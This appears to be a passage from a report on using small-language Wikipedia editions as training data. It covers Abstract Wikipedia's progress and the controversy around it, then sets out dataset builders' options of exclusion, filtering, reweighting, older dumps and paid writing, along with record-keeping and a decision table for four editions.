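Denny Vrandečić, who co-founded the Wikidata database, gave an example of the idea in 2013. An article would contain codes for a sentence pattern, Berlin, Germany and the concept of a capital. From these, the software would produce "Berlin is the capital of Germany" in English and *Berlin ist die Hauptstadt Deutschlands* in German. The German sentence adds an *-s* to the country's name, *Deutschland*, which a bot that only pastes names into blanks would leave out. Abstract Wikipedia instead uses small programs that apply each language's grammar, together with lists of word forms in Wikidata. The programs are kept on Wikifunctions, a public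 library that volunteers can edit.

Supporters think this avoids several faults of bot stubs. The facts come from Wikidata, so an editor can correct a population figure once and the correction can reach every language. Lsjbot's articles keep the old figure until someone changes them. Correcting a grammar program can also improve every sentence that uses it. The MacArthur Foundation's *A Path to a World Where Everyone Can Share* gives the Swahili edition as an example of one that needs this help, because its 50 active editors are too few to keep its articles up to date.

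The approach could be particularly useful for a language like Greenlandic, because a program can follow rules for joining suffixes without learning them from millions of sentences. But someone has to write those rules, which takes knowledge of both the language and programming.

The project has moved slowly since the Foundation's board approved it in 2020. The Signpost (2023) reported on an evaluation by four Google employees who had worked on the project. They saw a substantial risk that it would fail. They recommended separating it from Wikifunctions and using one common system for generating text, built on existing open-source software if possible. The Foundation refused to separate the two and argued that existing systems could not handle some languages, including many African ones.

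Abstract Wikipedia opened for public preview as a separate site in March 2026. It reached 1,000 pages in April, according to Wikimedia's news page. In May, Wikimedia's *Tech News 2026* (2026) named the Malayalam, Bengali, Dagbani, Arabic and Indonesian editions as possible pilots. In July, volunteers opened a formal discussion about whether to pause the expansion or close the project. According to *Foundation rejects voluntary recognition of union* (Kolbe, Czarking0 and colleagues, 2026), the Foundation replied that it was confident in its approach and expected quality to improve.

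Contributors to Wikifunctions' *Project chat* (2026) argued that summer about the project's condition. John Samuel thought it was too early to judge a four-month-old preview and that its repetitive sentences could be fixed, for example by using pronouns. Qcne answered that the Foundation had expected the first articles in 2023 and already planned to add them to other editions. Qcne argued that if it was too early to evaluate the project, it was also too early to release it.

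Amir Aharoni, who has worked on translating Wikipedia's software for more than 16 years, looked at how many languages the articles worked in. He rarely found one he could read entirely in German or French, even though volunteers had translated thousands of Wikifunctions labels into those languages. Vrandečić pointed out that contributors at a conference had written articles in several languages, including Tyap, which is spoken in Nigeria. But he acknowledged that the Tyap editor could use the site because he also knew English.

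Correcting mistakes in abstract articles is a serious problem for a small edition. A Tyap speaker can correct a mistake in an ordinary article directly on the page, but a mistake in an abstract article may be in a program, and the speaker may need English and some technical skill to fix it. In interviews cited in *Machines in the Margins*, Wikipedia editors were willing to accept machine learning tools but considered it very important to keep overall control.

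Abstract Wikipedia could also be better for readers than for training. Even perfect grammar programs would produce many sentences with the same few patterns. Builders would need to recognize these sentences, and the usual method might not work. If an edition's pages contained only instructions to display abstract articles, the finished sentences would be missing from its dump, but a web crawl would collect them. This matters for Dagbani, where English text in Wikipedia has already misled the software that selects web pages.

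### What dataset builders can do

Leaving out an edition is the simplest choice, and little is lost if the edition is tiny or better text is available. The builder should still check for copies of its articles on other websites and for selection software trained on the edition.

Filtering keeps more text, but it works only for faults that a program or a reader can identify. If neither can separate the good articles from the bad, a builder can keep the edition and reduce its weight. Suppose a language has 10 million words of doubtful Wikipedia text and 5 million words of good newspaper text. Wikipedia makes up two-thirds of the training text if a model trains on everything once, but only a third if it trains on the newspapers four times. The model still trains on every bad sentence, though, and it may start to memorize the newspapers.

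An older dump can help if the damage began on a known date. For example, a Volapük dump from before June 2007 has about 5,000 articles and none of the bot articles that followed. Builders can also use page histories to reconstruct an edition as it was on an earlier date, except for pages that editors have since deleted. For Scots, however, a recent dump is safer.

Paying for text is the only choice that adds good writing. At 500 words a day, one writer could produce 50,000 words in 100 working days, roughly the size of the whole Greenlandic edition. That is far too little to train a model from scratch, but it could provide a test set independent of Wikipedia or examples for adapting an existing model. OKA's experience suggests that the budget also has to cover checking the text.

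Besides money, a lack of software support may be an obstacle. Stanford HAI's *How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion?* estimates that more than 6,000 living languages lack support in mainstream devices and software. People who can't easily type their language need that support before they can write much training text.

They also need a say in how developers use it. *Inuktitut AI technology still vital amidst global slowdown, Northern developers say* (Baker, 2026) quotes Ali Mehdi of Heritage Lab, a company in northern Quebec that built an Inuktitut translation tool with local people. Mehdi complains that ChatGPT answers Inuktitut questions in gibberish, and he blames the use of Inuit data without consulting the communities. Consultation would have put developers in touch with people who could point out bad text, though consent alone would not make the answers correct.

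### Records worth keeping

A builder should keep a copy of the dump and record its date. Wikipedia gives each version of an article its own number, and recording these numbers lets other people find the exact text unless editors have deleted the page.

Each article also needs a label for how it was produced, such as "template", "machine translation" or "unknown", along with the supporting evidence. A bot account is strong evidence, and an unusual burst of new pages is weaker evidence. The labels should leave out editors' names, because strangers harassed the Scots editor after his work became known. In June, The Signpost (2026) covered a proposed system for tagging AI involvement. Such tags could save builders a lot of investigation, although they would rely on contributors to be honest.

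For filters, the record should include their settings, such as the similarity threshold and how the software split the text, and the order in which the builder applied the filters. It should also list the removed articles so that a later builder can restore them if a filter proves too strict.

Speakers' judgments are the most expensive records to replace, so the builder should keep each reader's rating of each passage, the instructions given to readers, and the dialect or spelling each reader normally uses. Averages alone would hide disagreements between readers. If the readers agree to publication, other dataset builders can use the ratings too.

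### Four decisions

The table applies these options to four editions, assuming that the builder wants a model that can write the language.

| Edition | Main fault | Test that shows it | Defensible choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cebuano | Millions of articles from a few hundred templates | Search for near-duplicates | Filter strictly, limit the articles from each template and add everyday text from elsewhere |
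| Acehnese | Many near-duplicates in a small edition | Search for near-duplicates, then compare models trained on raw, filtered and random text | Remove empty pages and exact copies, keep most of the rest and adapt an existing model |
| Scots | English sentences with some Scots words | Scots speakers read a random sample | Use a recent dump, remove the American's remaining text and have speakers check a new sample |
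| Greenlandic | Unintelligible text and machine translation | Greenlandic speakers read every article | Leave it out, except for articles that a speaker approves |

Filtering is easiest to defend for Cebuano, where it clearly helped the small model. The bot also wrote nearly all of the articles that remain after filtering, so a builder should keep their weight in the training data low too. The facts about islands and beetles are available in the original databases, where they may have been corrected since.

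The choice for Acehnese is more tentative because filtering hurt one model and helped another. A builder who repeats the comparison and finds that a stricter filter consistently helps should use that filter.

For Scots, the decision depends on how many of 100 random passages from the recent dump speakers reject. If they reject 5, the edition is probably good enough to use with light filtering. If they reject 50, the builder should keep only articles that speakers have checked, or give the edition a very low weight.

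Excluding the Greenlandic edition loses little, because so little of it was usable. Greenland's government and newspapers publish in Greenlandic, so a builder would do better to ask them for permission to use their text.
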